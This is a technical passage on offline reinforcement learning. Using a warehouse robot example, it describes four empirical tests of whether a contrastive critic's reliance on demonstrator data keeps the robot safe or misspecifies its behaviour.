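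## How to test which role the dependence plays in a given system

A trained robot may behave safely because of its critic, because it was penalized for departing from the demonstrator, or because the recordings it learned from contain little besides cautious behavior. Four tests help to distinguish these causes. The core measurement in each comes from published experiments, mostly with critics that are not contrastive. Using these measurements to judge whether a contrastive critic's dependence on the demonstrator is a safeguard or a misspecification is an inference.

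Suppose a warehouse has two forks. At the north fork, the robot chooses between a four-step detour and the harmless gap A1. At the south fork, it chooses between a similar detour and the narrow gap A2, where one in ten attempts to drive through ends in a crash. From each fork, the operator made 1,000 recorded trips and entered the gap on 100 of them. As before, the operator drove on after 18% of entries into A1 and 20% of entries into A2. The discount is 0.9, the critic is ideal, and the actor uses success conditioning in its KL-penalty form. The robot therefore enters each gap on 2.4% of visits and, once inside, always drives on.

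### Retrain with a wrong critic

The first test is to retrain the actor with the critic's output replaced by zero, random numbers, or its negative, while keeping the data, networks and penalty fixed. Each combination of state, action and goal should keep the same random number throughout training, since fresh noise at every update would average out. The table shows the results at the south fork. The random scores lie between 0 and 1, and their results are averaged over many draws.

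| Critic's output | Enters A2 | Drives on once inside | Crashes per 1,000 trips | Reaches the dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.4% | always | 2.4 | 99.8% |
| Zero | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 92% |
| Random | about 11% | about 21% | about 2.2 | about 91% |
| Negated | 33% | never | 0 | 67% |

The crash rate stays low with every replacement, so the data and the penalty are enough to keep it low. The critic cuts entries into the gap to a quarter of the operator's rate but makes the robot five times as likely to drive on after entering, so its two effects nearly cancel.

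If crashes had become much more common with a wrong critic, the critic would have been contributing to safety. If they had not, that would be weaker evidence that the critic was not contributing. A greedy robot with the same critic and no penalty would take the detour every time and never crash, so the critic could also have protected the robot by itself.

This test adapts the wrong-reward experiments of Li and colleagues, who replaced the reward labels and then trained the whole agent. Their version applies directly when a second learner uses the critic's output as its reward. They also propose a score for how strongly a dataset steers an agent toward good behavior regardless of the reward:

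$$\text{estimated positive bias}=\frac{\hat J^{*}}{\max\{\hat J^{*}-\min\{J_{\text{zero}},\,J_{\text{rand}},\,J_{\text{neg}}\},\,0\}}$$

Here $\hat J^{*}$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other three terms are the true returns of agents trained with the wrong rewards. The score is 1 if the worst of these agents has a return of zero and infinite if it matches the best possible return. With 100 as the best return for the hopper, ATAC's results give a score of 11.8 on the medium data and 1.9 on the more varied medium-replay data.

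At the south fork, the best discounted value is 0.81 and the negated critic gives 0.486, for a score of 2.5. The recordings therefore steer the robot only weakly toward the dock, though they keep crashes rare. The score can also make a dataset look better than it is, because three wrong rewards may miss the worst policy that the formal definition considers.

If the cloning term is goal-conditioned, setting the critic to zero leaves the success-conditioned policy, which still depends on $Q^{\beta}$. To remove that dependence, the engineer also has to pair the cloned actions with random goals.

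Eysenbach and colleagues' AntMaze results are close to a published zero-critic test. On the "medium-diverse" data, goal-conditioned cloning reached the goal in 67.3% of attempts and the contrastive agent with five critics in 71.5%. On "large-diverse" the rates were 36.9% and 54.1%, so the critic mattered more there. However, the cloning figures come from another paper's implementation, and none of these success rates measures safety.

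Measuring the rate of a rare harm takes far more trials than measuring a success rate. Li and colleagues evaluated each setting with ten training runs of 50 episodes each. At 2 crashes per 1,000 trips, there is a 37% chance that those 500 episodes include no crash. Telling a rate of 2 per 1,000 from 4 takes about 12,000 trips per setting at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Distinguishing the entry rates of 10% and 2.4% takes only about 150, so counting the steps that lead to a crash requires far fewer trips than counting crashes. More trips with one trained policy can't replace more training runs, because the crash rate may differ between runs.

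### Measure how far the policy moved

The second test compares the new policy with the behavior policy at states from $N$ successful recordings held out of training. Russo gives the estimator

$$\widehat{\Gamma}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\chi^{2}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t^{(i)})\,\|\,\beta(\cdot\mid s_t^{(i)})\big).$$

Under exact success conditioning, its expected value equals the relative first-order improvement, which weights each state by how often the old policy visited it. Because arriving late is worth less here, the engineer should keep a successful trip of $T$ steps with probability $0.9^{T-1}$.

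The estimator gives 0.174 on average at the north fork. The choice at the fork contributes 0.064 of this, and the robot's new tendency to finish A1 contributes 0.110. The robot's actual value rises only 9%, from 0.672 to 0.733, because it now enters A1 less often and so has fewer chances to finish it.

A contrastive critic allows a further check that is not in Russo's paper. The engineer can compute the action-influence from $e^{f}$ instead of $Q^{\beta}$, because the unknown $p(g)$ cancels. At the fork this also gives 0.064, as it should under success conditioning. If a greedy robot's operator takes the dangerous shortcut B on 5% of visits, the action-influence is about 0.0006, but the policy has moved by 19. A gap this large shows that the actor is not using success conditioning, and the engineer should check which rare action it has amplified.

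A small movement does not show that the robot moved in a safe direction, because raising entries into the gap from 10% to 17.6% gives the same $\chi^2$ as lowering them to 2.4%. The estimator also leaves out states that appear only in failed recordings.

Limited data can inflate the result. If an engineer estimates the new policy by counting actions in $n$ successful examples at a state with $m$ available actions, chance alone adds about $(m-1)/n$ to the result. With 11 actions and 100 examples, this adds 0.1, which would look like a 10% improvement even if no action mattered.

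Errors in estimating how often the operator takes rare actions can hide a real change. If the operator takes an action on 0.1% of visits and the robot takes it on 5%, that action contributes 2.4 to the $\chi^2$ divergence. If an imitation model estimates the operator's rate at 1%, the contribution falls to 0.16. Russo also warns against using only the action in each recording instead of the full probabilities. At the north fork, that shortcut would give 0.021 instead of 0.064.

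### Compare predicted and achieved values

For the third test, the engineer runs the robot and compares the critic's prediction for each chosen action with the discounted result. With the binary classification loss, the prediction is $p(g)\,e^{f}$. Other contrastive losses can leave an unknown factor in the prediction for each goal, so Zhang and colleagues claim only relative values for their critic. The engineer can choose the factor that makes the average prediction match the average result in held-out recordings. The quasimetric network of Myers and colleagues fixes the factor by requiring the distance from a goal to itself to be zero.

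On detours, the predicted and achieved values are both 0.729. On entries into the gaps, the critic predicts 0.162, but the robot achieves 0.9 in A1 and 0.81 in A2. Results above the prediction are consistent with ordinary improvement over the demonstrator, as in the non-contrastive one-step experiments of Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues. But the robot achieves the gain in A2 by driving through a gap where the operator usually turned back, so an improvement in goal-reaching can also increase danger.

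If only unrecorded actions turn out worse than predicted, the likely cause is extrapolation error. If recorded actions also turn out worse than predicted, the robot may lack the demonstrator's skill or information, as in the lava corridor, or the recordings may omit failures, as when someone deletes the recorded crashes in shortcut B.

Averages over a few trips reveal little about the gaps. The robot enters A2 about once in 41 visits to the south fork, and there is a 79% chance that 100 trips will include no crash. Starting the robot at the mouth of A2 for 30 trials raises the chance of seeing a crash to 96%. It is better to run these trials in simulation.

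### List the states where two critics disagree

In the fourth test, the engineer trains one critic for the behavior policy and another for the optimal policy on the same recordings, then lists the states where the critics rank the actions differently. Temporal Metric Distillation can provide both critics if the engineer trains it once with the contrastive loss alone and once with the two added constraints.

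Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues set a partial precedent with 100 random gridworlds, where they used Q-learning with unlimited data to determine the best action in each state. An engineer can't determine the best actions in a warehouse this way, and the optimal-value critic is itself an estimate, so disagreements about actions with few or no recordings may be errors. The engineer should also train each critic several times and discard disagreements that change from run to run.

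In the example, the list has two entries. At both forks, the behavior critic scores the detour above the gap by 1.50. The optimal-value critic scores A1 higher by 0.21 and A2 higher by 0.11. Neither critic measures damage, so a person has to inspect the gaps and decide which of the operator's habits the robot should keep.

This inspection matters because the recordings contain few completed trips. The operator drove on through A2 only 20 times, and there is a 12% chance that none of those trips ended in a crash. If none did, the optimal-value critic would value A2 at 0.9, the same as A1. The 18 clean trips through A1 are also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a crash risk of up to 15%, which is higher than the actual risk in A2. Calling A1 harmless therefore requires other evidence, such as a measurement of the gap.

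The list can miss dangerous habits that the operator always carries through. Both critics prefer shortcut B to the detour, so it never appears.

### The verdict on the two forks

Suppose measurements confirm that A1 is wide enough and A2 is not. Demonstrator dependence is then a misspecification at the north fork, because the robot achieves a value of 0.733 when it could achieve 0.9, and its rare trips through A1 go well. The engineer can correct this by recording more trips in which the operator finishes A1, or by using the optimal-value critic only at that fork.

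At the south fork, whether the dependence is a safeguard depends on what the behavior critic is compared with. With an optimal-value critic and the same penalty, the robot would enter A2 on 11% of visits and always drive on, causing 11 crashes per 1,000 trips. The behavior critic leads to 2.4 crashes per 1,000 trips, which is much better but slightly worse than the 2.0 from copying the operator without any critic. Its low score for A2 is a partial safeguard that fails once the robot is inside the gap. The engineer should forbid entry to A2 rather than rely on the score, and should not replace the critic throughout the warehouse just because it is wrong about A1.
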